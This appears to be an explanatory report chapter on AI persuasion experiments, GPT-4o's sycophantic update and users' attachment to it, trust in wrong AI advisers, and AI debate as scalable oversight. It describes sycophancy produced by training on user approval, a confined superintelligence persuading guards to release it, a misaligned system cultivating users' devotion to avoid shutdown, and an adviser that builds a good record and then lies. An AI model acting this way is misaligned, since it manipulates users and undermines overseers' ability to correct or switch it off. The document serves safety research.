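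The number of claims can't be the whole explanation. The coached debaters made 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which brought them to between four and five. The limited AI made about 12 and persuaded no better, so the debaters' claims must have been more persuasive on average. The experiment also limited length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered more. A listener who gets 294 words at once may have less chance to think of objections than one who waits a minute and a half for each short reply.

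### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026, the researchers invited all the listeners to a follow-up survey. In the experiments on opinions, 2,782 people rated their agreement again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI was still 1.5 points more persuasive than the humans. The remaining effect is some evidence that the AI really changed people's minds, because people who had only wanted to please the researchers would have had little reason to give a similar answer months later.

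About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers gave participants another £1 and again let them donate part of it. Neither the people who had talked with the AI nor those who had talked with a canvasser donated measurably more than the comparison group.

Most of the fading may happen early. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. If an effect lost 60% of what was left every month, only about 0.01% would remain after ten months (0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001). In the 2026 follow-up, about 14% remained, so some of the change seems to last much longer than the rest, though the two studies used different models and people.

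Some effects may not fade so quickly. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that short conversations with a chatbot made people judge norm violations more strictly or more leniently, depending on which way the chatbot argued. The changes had grown somewhat two weeks later. That is too soon to show that they were permanent, but people may retain a moral judgement more easily than the facts in an argument about transport policy.

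A persuader that can talk with someone again also doesn't need a lasting effect. Suppose that each monthly conversation added 13 points and that 40% of the accumulated effect survived until the next one. Just after each conversation, the total would approach

13 + (13 × 0.4) + (13 × 0.4²) + … = 13 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 22 points.

Nobody has shown that the effects of repeated conversations add up like this. People might tire of the subject, and those who already agree can't shift as much further. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations among the questions for future research.

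### Whether humans are near the limit

In 2023, Altman predicted that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. The 2026 results support him if "superhuman persuasion" means doing better than experts in a text conversation with a stranger. But people also use the phrase to mean being able to talk almost anyone into almost anything, and an average shift of 13 points on a political question is very far from that.

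People who expect a superintelligence to be much more persuasive argue that persuasion can go further than the best human manipulators have taken it. A system could combine the talents of many such people, think for the equivalent of weeks before each sentence, and rehearse the conversation with simulated listeners. It would never lose its temper or forget what the listener had told it. Professional Go barely improved for 66 years before programs overtook the best players, so a plateau in human skill does not mean that the best humans are close to perfect. In the persuasion experiments, elite debaters were only 3.6 points more persuasive than random laypeople, and the AI was another 4.6 points ahead of the debaters, a lead that should not have been possible if humans were near the limit.

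Sceptics reply that persuasion depends more on the other person than chess does. A forced checkmate works whatever the opponent does, but a listener can refuse to agree, leave, forget the argument or ask someone else. In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues noted that some influential theories of communication propose hard psychological limits on how far people can be persuaded.

They also found that ten times more computing power in training added only 1.6 points. If that trend continued, raising the effect from 10.6 points to 50 would take about 25 tenfold increases, or roughly 10²⁵ times as much computing power. This is a poor way to predict how persuasive a superintelligence would be, since better post-training could raise the effect without a larger model, and a far more capable system might find methods that nobody has tried. But it suggests that making present models bigger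 would not be enough to produce an effect that large.

Competing AIs could limit the effect further. Each participant in these experiments heard one side, while a voter might talk with an AI from each party and keep roughly the same views. This protection depends on both sides having equally good AI. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a company could favor one side even if everyone had the same access, because it decides which positions its models will argue for. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, sees risks in every way of allocating this ability. If the market allocates it, advertising could become much more effective, and if only governments have it, authoritarian ones could use it to stay in power.

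Even a modest improvement in persuasion could matter when a system needs to persuade only one person. Suppose ten people guard a confined superintelligence and any one of them could release it. If it had an independent 10% chance of persuading each guard, its chance of persuading at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. With a 20% chance for each guard, this would rise to 89%. If release instead required three particular guards to agree, the chances would be only 0.1% and 0.8%. The number of people who must approve a decision can therefore matter more than the system's persuasiveness, as long as it can't use one guard to influence another.

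The experiments are good evidence that it is possible to be more persuasive than human experts. They are weak evidence of how much more persuasive a superintelligence could be, because the systems tested were much less capable and had only minutes with each listener.

### What the experiments left out

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, a misaligned superintelligence talks with powerful officials by video for hours every day. No experiment has tested conditions close to these.

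The listeners in the main studies talked only briefly with strangers, human or artificial, so these studies did not test the effect of a long relationship. *Tailored to you* (2026) did find that over successive sessions people considered a chatbot more competent, felt closer to it and told it more about themselves. *Talk2AI* (2026) has collected data for studying repeated persuasion from 770 Italian adults, each of whom discussed one topic with the same AI model once a week for four weeks.

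In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025), people's rate of agreement with an AI rose from 20.9% to 28.5% over four weeks, while their independent thinking did not measurably change. Some of the extra agreement was probably deserved, since the conversations made people less likely to believe misinformation. But people who agree more without thinking more would have trouble noticing if the system's advice got worse.

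The stakes were also low. Someone deciding whether to sell their house would probably think longer than someone giving away a few pence, and might consult a friend or a lawyer. They might also be more anxious, and so more willing to rely on a confident adviser. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to people the listener already knows and trusts.

Speech could reduce the AI's lead, because nobody can listen to 294 words in a second; at an ordinary pace, they take about two minutes. People may also gain more than AI does from a warm voice or a familiar face. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which political videos were only slightly more persuasive than the same messages in text.

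Finally, the researchers chose what each AI argued for. A system with aims of its own could choose the topic, the moment and the listener, and might present its case as neutral advice. It could also persuade gradually, by slightly slanting one summary and leaving an option out of another, so that no single conversation looked like an attempt to persuade. By contrast, an honest adviser that gave both sides of an issue would presumably shift opinions less than the AIs in these experiments, which were told to persuade people.

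### Limits on length and speed

Making AI systems write shorter messages and send them more slowly could be a simple safeguard. These limits lowered the persuasive effect by 4.2 points without any need to judge whether the system was honest or its claims were true. But the limited AI was still as persuasive as coached elite debaters. Listeners also found it more humanlike, so the limits might make a system that hid what it was harder to recognise.

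Short messages would make many useful conversations worse. Under the experiment's limits of 51 words every 92 seconds, a 1,500-word explanation of a cancer diagnosis would arrive in 30 pieces over 46 minutes. A patient reading 240 words a minute could finish the same text in just over six minutes. An adviser that had to be brief might also leave out side effects, exceptions or reasons for doubt, which are often what the patient most needs to know.

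What makes a conversation informative also makes it persuasive. A cap on length restricts a chatbot that is correcting someone's false belief about vaccines as well as one that is creating such a belief. The limited AI also packed more into each sentence. Its replies were 81% shorter than the full-length ones, but it made only 68% fewer claims per conversation, so a tighter cap might yield a list of claims with no explanation.

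A cap would probably do the most good where people haven't asked for advice, such as in political messages and fundraising. A campaign bot has little need to send 300 words in a second, but patients have good reason to ask for a full explanation. The cap would be hard to enforce because anyone running an open model can remove it, and the small open model in the 2025 study was already as persuasive as much larger ones.

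For important decisions, a waiting period may protect people better than keeping the adviser's explanations short. The adviser could explain itself at whatever length the person wanted, and the person would then have weeks to check its claims or get a second opinion, perhaps from a rival AI arguing the other side. The follow-up results suggest that much of the persuasive effect would fade in that time if the adviser couldn't renew it every day. The person might forget good arguments too, so a written copy would help. But waiting is no use in an emergency, and a government that feared a rival's superintelligence might not feel able to wait.

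## GPT-4o: what happened when people kept one AI as a long-term companion

Listeners in the persuasion experiments each spent a few minutes with a stranger, while some users of GPT-4o kept talking with it for well over a year. OpenAI added the model to its chatbot, ChatGPT, in May 2024 and gradually let the chatbot remember more about each user. GPT-4o was far from superintelligent, but it was the first AI system that very many people treated as a long-term conversation partner.

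### How ChatGPT came to remember its users

OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) announced a small test of a memory feature on 13 February 2024, three months before GPT-4o came out. Users could tell the chatbot to remember something, or it could pick up details by itself. In one example, a parent mentions that their toddler loves jellyfish. When the parent later asks for help with a birthday card, the chatbot suggests a jellyfish in a party hat.

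In September 2024, OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory feature to free users and most paying ones. From 10 April 2025, ChatGPT could draw on all of a paying subscriber's past conversations, and from 3 June on a free user's recent ones. Neowin's *ChatGPT gets big memory upgrade* (2025) quotes Altman as writing that the April change pointed towards AI systems "that get to know you over your life". Users have to explain less to such a system, but they may find it harder to tell what its answers are based on. For example, deleting a conversation did not delete the memories ChatGPT had saved from it.

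### The update of April 2025

Two weeks after the memory upgrade, OpenAI changed GPT-4o itself. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for 25 April described "subtle changes to the way it responds", but the new version was so sycophantic that the company withdrew it within days.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company released and withdrew the update. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Besides flattering people, the update had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

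The update did well on OpenAI's standard question sets, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update on the strength of the good results, despite the testers' unease. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, even when the results were good.

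### How training on approval produces flattery

After a language model has learned from a large body of text, its developers train it on examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning. As OpenAI describes this last step, the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals can cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

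A much simplified version of the total reward is

R = (1 − w) × Q + w × A

where Q is an answer's quality according to the other signals, A is how much users approve of it, and w is the weight on approval. Suppose someone asks about putting their savings into a café. A candid answer that sets out the risks scores 0.9 for quality and 0.5 for approval. An enthusiastic answer scores 0.6 for quality and 0.9 for approval. If w is 0.2, the candid answer wins by 0.82 to 0.66. If w is 0.5, the enthusiastic answer wins by 0.75 to 0.70.

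These scores are invented, and OpenAI has not published its real weights. But the example shows how changing the weights can reverse which answer the training favours, here once w passes about 0.43. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI also found that memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that this was true in general.

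This process can produce a flattering model even if nobody intends it to. People rate an answer just after reading it, when they know how it made them feel but not how the café will do. A model trained on their approval can raise its score by making them feel better, whether or not its advice is good, much as the oracle that bankrupted a sound company raised its score by making the world more predictable.

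The trial with users measured clicks, preferences and usage, which are close to what the new training signal had rewarded, so a favourable result was likely even if the advice had become worse.

### Approval of bad advice

Two later studies suggest that the problem goes beyond one update. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) compared 11 leading models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often. It also reports two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Participants who talked with a sycophantic model became surer that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Training a model on those ratings would make it even more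 sycophantic.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma et al., 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for signs that people were handing over their judgement. In some, the chatbot confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them. In others, it judged a partner it knew only from the user's account, or wrote messages to that partner which the user apparently sent word for word. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the conversation could seriously distort someone's picture of reality, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include about 77,000 such cases.

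Users rated conversations with this potential for harm higher than others. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that the user had acted on the chatbot's words or value judgements, and some of these users expressed regret. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated their conversations highly. Asking for feedback later might therefore correct some bad advice, but not advice that leaves a person content with a false belief.

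The researchers could see only what users typed, so they couldn't confirm what happened afterwards. Some people who ask for a complete script may have thought hard about what they want to say.

### Removal, return and retirement

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT along with seven other models. Anyone who reopened an old conversation with GPT-4o got replies from GPT-5. Willison (2025), a software developer, wrote that the loss of GPT-4o was the biggest complaint in a public question session with OpenAI's staff.

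OpenAI gave way quickly. On 8 August, in a statement that Willison reproduced, Altman said Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o. By 12 August it was back for all paying users, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reports that Altman promised "plenty of notice" if the company ever removed it again. On 15 August, OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer, with small acknowledgements such as "Good question". It said its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy, but that making a model warm without making it sycophantic was still a research problem.

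OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for the second and final time on 13 February 2026, 15 days after announcing the decision on 29 January (OpenAI, 2026). The company said that newer models now had the warmth and creative ability that people had valued in GPT-4o, and that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. But free users had not been able to choose it since August, so the share among people who had the choice was probably higher. Even 0.1% of 100 million users is 100,000 people. Business and education customers could keep GPT-4o in their own customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and software developers could still pay to use it in their products.

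Users still had their old conversations, but a different model continued them, so memory alone had not preserved the companion. The April update had also changed the model's behavior, but without changing its name. A person who had found GPT-4o sensible for eleven months now had an adviser with different habits. By then, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in under a year. People who talk to one AI over a long period may therefore not know when the system whose track record they trust has changed.

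### Trials of a month's use

The protests showed that some people were strongly attached to GPT-4o, but not how common this attachment was or whether it was good or bad for them.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic. They then measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

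The assigned differences had small and mixed effects. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than freely chosen topics did, but tended to make them less dependent. The clearest pattern was that heavier users were lonelier, more dependent and spent less time with others, whichever group they were in. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot beyond the daily minimum, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of the reverse. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one at all made people better or worse off.

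Kirk and colleagues, in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), varied the AI's behaviour more precisely by altering a language model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. This method resembles the search for concepts in AlphaZero, except that the researchers used the list of numbers they found to change the model's behaviour. Their trials involved 3,532 people, some of whom talked with the AI repeatedly for a month.

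People enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions at first but less over time, while their attachment and their intention to seek AI companionship in future grew. Psychologists associate liking something less while wanting it more with dependence. A month of use did not measurably improve their mental or social health. Moderately relationship-seeking versions produced the strongest attachment, so a company that looked only for excessive friendliness could miss the versions that people find hardest to give up.

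In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week and 0.03% of messages showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With roughly 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people. The estimate depends on where the company drew the line between ordinary warmth and unhealthy reliance, and OpenAI warned that such rare conversations are hard to count. That month it also added a section to its guidelines for how its models should behave. OpenAI says the section discourages language that could isolate users from other people or make them emotionally reliant on the chatbot.

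### Benefits, and attachment without harm

OpenAI reported that people who protested at losing GPT-4o liked its warmth and conversational style and used it to develop creative ideas, reasons that had little to do with illness or delusion. Research on companion chatbots has found more direct benefits. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, by De Freitas and colleagues, found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, at least for a while. Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, and 3% said that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The survey relied on the students' own reports and had no comparison group, but even a small real effect would matter a great deal.

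Another reasonable objection is that attachment isn't necessarily harmful. People grieve for pets and miss fictional characters without anyone calling it a disorder. For someone who is housebound or recently widowed, the alternative to an AI companion may be no company at all, though critics sometimes seem to assume it is a circle of friends. On this view, the distress of August 2025 shows only that OpenAI took away, without warning, something people valued.

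This objection is persuasive about fondness. Kirk and colleagues found no lasting benefit on average, but also no clear damage to health, so their results do not refute it. The objection is less persuasive about reliance on the companion's opinions. A widow who enjoys talking to a chatbot every evening may be better off. But if she also lets it decide whether to sell her house, the quality of its advice matters no matter how much she enjoys its company, and her fondness may make her less inclined to question that advice.

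### Trust in an adviser that keeps being wrong

A user could be fond of an adviser and still learn when to ignore it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn this from repeated conversations.

Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant and could change their answers. The researchers decided in advance which answer the assistant would argue for. In the first four conversations it was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the participant. In the fifth it always disagreed with the participant. The assistant could refer back to earlier conversations, so participants dealt with one continuing partner,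 though only for five conversations. The instructions warned them that the assistant might not always be correct.

In some versions, participants learned the correct answer after every conversation. The table shows the share who adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Fifth question and adviser | Told correct answers? | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
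|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure, GPT-4.5 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Participant unsure, GPT-4.5 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Participant sure and correct, GPT-4.5 | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Participant sure and correct, GPT-4.5 | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| Participant sure, GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| Participant sure, human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

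Calibrated trust would look very different from the second row. One simple way to estimate an adviser's accuracy from s correct answers out of n is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

This gives 5/6, or 83%, after four correct answers out of four, and 1/6, or 17%, after four wrong ones. In the second case, a listener with only two options should usually do the opposite of what the adviser recommends. Participants who didn't learn the correct answers were about equally likely to follow the assistant whether it had been right or wrong all four times. Even those who had just seen it fail four times, and rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, followed it 61% of the time if they were unsure of their own answer.

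In the fifth conversation, the assistant always argued for a wrong answer when participants were sure of the correct one. If it had been right in the four earlier conversations and participants had been told so, it talked 67% of them out of the correct answer, compared with 38% if they hadn't been told. Feedback protected people from an assistant that was always wrong, but made them more vulnerable to one that built up a good record and then lied, a strategy also open to a liar in Deception Chess.

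A good record was not enough by itself to persuade most participants. When the researchers replaced the conversation with a one-line message giving an answer, only 25% of participants dropped a correct answer, even though the adviser had a perfect and confirmed record. In the experiment with human advisers, a good record gave the advisers no clear advantage, perhaps because many could not explain even a correct answer well.

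Trust in the AI began high. In their first conversation, 83% of participants who disagreed with GPT-5 adopted its answer, compared with 50% for a human adviser. Jones and colleagues conclude that people mostly lose trust in AI systems rather than gain it. That may be slightly too strong, because most of the answers behind the first-conversation figure were correct, while only half of those in the fifth conversation were. In a fairer comparison, which the researchers had not planned, GPT-5's success at persuading participants rose from 74% to 90% after four correct answers.

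People were also poor at telling mistakes from deception. After four wrong answers, they thought it about equally likely that the assistant had made errors and that someone had instructed it to mislead them. The difference matters because checking an adviser's calculations catches errors much better than it catches lies.

An AI's false arguments persuaded participants somewhat less often than its true ones, but mainly when participants were already confident. At 90% confidence, a true argument was about 17 percentage points more likely to succeed than a false one. At 50% confidence, the gap was about one point. People usually ask for advice when they are unsure, and even among answers given with at least 90% confidence, 45% were wrong.

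Some falsehoods were hard to defend. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would reach half its day-10 size. The answer is day 9, which anyone can check by doubling once, and an assistant instructed to argue for day 5 gave up in 54% of conversations. Across the experiments, people who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were harder to persuade, but those who claimed expertise in the subject were not.

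The results do not show that people would keep trusting a bad adviser for years. Each participant had five short conversations in one session, nobody earned money for being right, and most were students. Over a longer period, a user would probably notice some failures without anyone pointing them out. But feedback in ordinary life is slower and less clear than in the experiment. A written record of an adviser's predictions and their outcomes would help more than a general impression of how good the conversations had been.

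### Two legal responses

California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026, after parents sued chatbot companies over the suicides of teenagers. It covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the company must make clear that it isn't one. The company must also have a procedure for handling conversations about suicide. When it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

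China's rules on human-like AI services followed in July 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 went further than the Californian law. It told companies not to design services to replace human contact or create dependence, and to watch for signs of extreme emotion or addiction. Users would get a reminder after two hours of continuous use. If a user expressed an intention to kill themselves, a human would have to take over the conversation. The draft also called for companies to give users notice before withdrawing a service, which GPT-4o's users did not get in August 2025. To look for dependence, though, a company has to monitor intimate conversations, and users may not want the company or the state to have that information.

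Both approaches deal mainly with confusion about what the system is, with crises, and with very long sessions. Few adults who loved GPT-4o thought it was human. In the trust study, 94% of the people who talked with GPT-5 correctly judged that it was an AI, and most of them adopted its answer anyway. Break reminders also wouldn't reach someone who consults a chatbot for five minutes each morning and does whatever it recommends. A law aimed at this reliance might require companies to test for sycophancy and publish the results, or to tell users when they change a model but keep its name.

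### What carries over to a more capable system

Any system that developers trained on approval would still have an incentive to please, and a more capable system would be better at it. GPT-4o's flattery was crude enough for its makers to notice within a weekend. A far more capable system could adapt its flattery to each person. It might give someone who prides herself on welcoming criticism a steady supply of mild criticism that she enjoys accepting, but never a remark that would make her stop using the system. Detailed memory of the kind planned for a "personal superintelligence" would make this easier. Developers could reduce the incentive by rewarding advice according to its results, but the results of much of the most important advice would take years to appear.

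High initial trust might be less of a problem with an honest superintelligence, which would presumably be right far more often than its users. The assistant in the trust study was wrong because researchers had told it to be. People who followed a superintelligence's advice 90% of the time might even be following it too little. The danger would be the rare mistaken or dishonest answer, which people would be badly prepared for after a long run of good advice.

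GPT-4o's users also had bargaining power that users of a superintelligence may lack. They were paying customers who could move to a competitor, and they got their model back in five days. A company that earned more from using a superintelligence for its own research than from selling access, as OpenBrain might in *AI 2027*, would have less reason to listen to its users. People who had organised their work or their government around the superintelligence's advice might have no comparable system to switch to.

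Their success is also worrying because it shows that people who have grown attached to an AI system can make a company reverse its decision to withdraw it. There is no evidence that GPT-4o was trying to bring this about, and the stakes in this case were low. But a misaligned superintelligence would have good reason to make people love it, because millions of devoted users would make it much harder to switch off.

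## Debate: letting two AI systems argue before a human judge

When the assistant in the trust study argued for a wrong answer, nobody contradicted it, so participants had to find the flaw themselves. In debate, a second AI system of similar ability looks for the flaw, and a less capable judge picks the winner. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes the method as a way to get advice safely from highly capable AI. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) counts it among the main approaches to supervising systems whose work is too complex for people to judge directly.

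### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the original rules in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems see a question and each gives an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information. One system's win is the other's loss, but neither has to defend an assigned side, so both can give the same answer if they think it is right.

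"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge hears nothing about beaches or average temperatures, but if Alice had a stronger objection to Bali, she would have used it. A short exchange between strong debaters is therefore also evidence that the arguments they left out were weaker.

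The debates are mainly for training. Rewarding the winners is meant to produce systems that tell the truth because their opponents would expose a lie. Once trained, the systems could answer questions without a debate. The method depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They say only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

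### Adding up 1,024 numbers

Suppose a company wants the total of 1,024 invoices, and the judge has time to look at only one. Alice says the total is £512,300, and Bob says it is £512,293. Each then gives separate totals for the first and last 512 invoices, and the judge checks that each system's two figures add up to its overall total. Because the overall totals differ, Alice and Bob must disagree about at least one half. Say they both give £256,100 for the first half, but Alice gives £256,200 for the second and Bob gives £256,193.

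They split the second half in the same way and continue with whichever part they disagree on. Since 1,024 is 2¹⁰, they reach a single invoice after ten steps. Alice says invoice 777 is for £648, and Bob says £641. The judge looks at it and sees £641, so Bob wins.

The judge has done 20 short additions and read one invoice. Each doubling of the pile adds one step, so a billion invoices would take about 30 steps. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the prime numbers below a very large limit, where the judge ends by testing whether one number is prime.

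The last check shows that Alice said something false, but Bob's total could still be wrong, since he may have made mistakes about invoices that never came up. The reason to trust his total is that an honest and competent opponent could have refuted any wrong total by tracing the error to a single invoice. If both systems are wrong, the judge may never find out.

Debaters can narrow a disagreement in words too. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) imagine one AI system submitting a large change to a program while another looks for faults. The second system claims that one function gives a wrong result, then that a single step in it is to blame, and finally that the company runs a different version of a software library from the one the manual describes. A human can look up the version number without understanding the rest of the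 program.

### P, NP and PSPACE

To show how much debate could achieve in principle, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a simple program, H, that answers yes or no. H runs in polynomial time, so its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The table shows which problems H can settle, where q is the question and each x or y is a statement by a debater.

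| Help the judge receives | When the answer is yes | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) says yes | P |
| One adviser's proof | There is an x for which H(q, x) says yes | NP |
| One claim and one reply | There is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) says yes | Σ₂P |
| A debate that can lengthen with the question | There is an x₀ such that, for every x₁, there is an x₂, and so on, for which H says yes | PSPACE |

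One AI adviser is enough to show a human that a wedding seating plan can keep every pair of enemies at separate tables, because a finished plan is quick to check, even though finding one can be extremely hard. If the adviser says that no such plan exists, it may have no short proof. A second adviser arguing the opposite side solves this problem, because it can win by producing a plan if the claim is false.

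PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of moves. No judge could examine every possible game, but two perfect players can settle the question by playing one, and a novice can count the score. A club chess player who doubted AlphaZero's queen sacrifice could likewise ask a second copy of AlphaZero for the best reply and let the two copies finish the game. This would show whether the sacrifice worked, though the player might not understand why.

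Irving and colleagues describe these results as analogies. The mathematics assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never misjudges the final point. The first of these assumptions has caused theorists the most trouble.

### Arguments in which nobody can find the flaw

In the invoice example, an honest debater can work out the correct total for any part of the pile, so it always knows where its opponent has gone wrong. With some false arguments, an honest debater can't find the error. For example, a fast test can show that a 617-digit product of two large primes isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them.

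Suppose Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors into two ranges and says that neither contains a factor. Bob has run the test, so he knows that she is wrong about at least one range, but he can't tell which. Each time he guesses, she splits the range he picked in two and he has to guess again. After about 2,000 guesses they reach a single number, which is almost certainly not a factor, as Alice said, so Bob loses even though he was right that the original number isn't prime.

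This is the obfuscated-argument problem. Bob could escape it here by explaining the fast test to the judge. He would have more trouble if he doubted Alice because of long experience with similar problems, which he couldn't turn into steps a layperson could check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscated arguments arose unplanned in earlier debate experiments.

The judge can't take Bob's word that there is a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is false, a judge who checks one step at random will find nothing wrong 99.9% of the time, compared with 100% of the time if the argument is sound.

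*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps to win, even if its opponent can use exponentially many. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that humans could check. In the software example, the documentation would have to answer every plausible criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument humans could check can be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own version is short.

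Prover-estimator debate is designed to avoid writing everything out. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, says how probable each one is. Alice picks a claim she thinks he has misjudged, says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and breaks that claim down further. They continue until they reach a claim a human can check. Alice earns points in proportion to the errors she exposes in Bob's probabilities.

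Suppose one of Alice's ten claims is false and neither system knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. The claim Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw among ten more claims in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01. Bob no longer has to find the flaw, and Alice gains almost nothing by hiding it.

The guarantee for honest provers applies only if Alice can answer all the smaller claims herself and her argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each supporting claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of changing, where ρ is a modest number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of published studies find effective. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove that majority, so ρ is 1 ÷ ¼ = 4. For a proof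 with 100 steps that must all be correct, ρ is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step can make an error certain if exactly one randomly chosen step is always wrong.

An honest prover's average score is guaranteed to be at least

1 / ρ^(d+1)

where d is the depth of the debate. At a depth of three, this is 1/256 for the drug and one in 100 million for the proof. A reward that small would be useless in training, so the method suits conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence much better than long chains of reasoning. If Alice can't find a stable argument, she loses even when she is right, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the safer mistake. The theory is also still changing. In July 2026 they corrected an error in their main theorem, which had come from an earlier definition of stability.

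### Tests with weaker judges

Irving and colleagues tested debate using image software in place of people. Two programs saw a handwritten digit, and one argued for the correct digit while the other argued for a wrong one. They took turns revealing six pixels to a classifier that saw only those pixels. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% with the pixels the debaters chose. Accuracy was 74.4% when the program arguing for a wrong digit didn't have to say in advance which one it would argue for.

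*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises two later experiments, both from 2024, that used language models. Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters could read a passage hidden from the judge, because they could quote evidence from it. Kenton and colleagues found weak or no gains when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. A superintelligence would probably know more than a human judge and also reason better from the same facts.

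Elasky and colleagues also describe *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), in which Engels and colleagues had weaker AI systems oversee stronger ones in four games, including debate. They measured the gap in ability in Elo points, as in chess. At the same gap, oversight succeeded more often in debate than in the other three games, but in every game it succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger. If this continued, debate would work best between systems of similar ability, and people might have to rely on a chain of AI systems, each judging one slightly more capable than itself.

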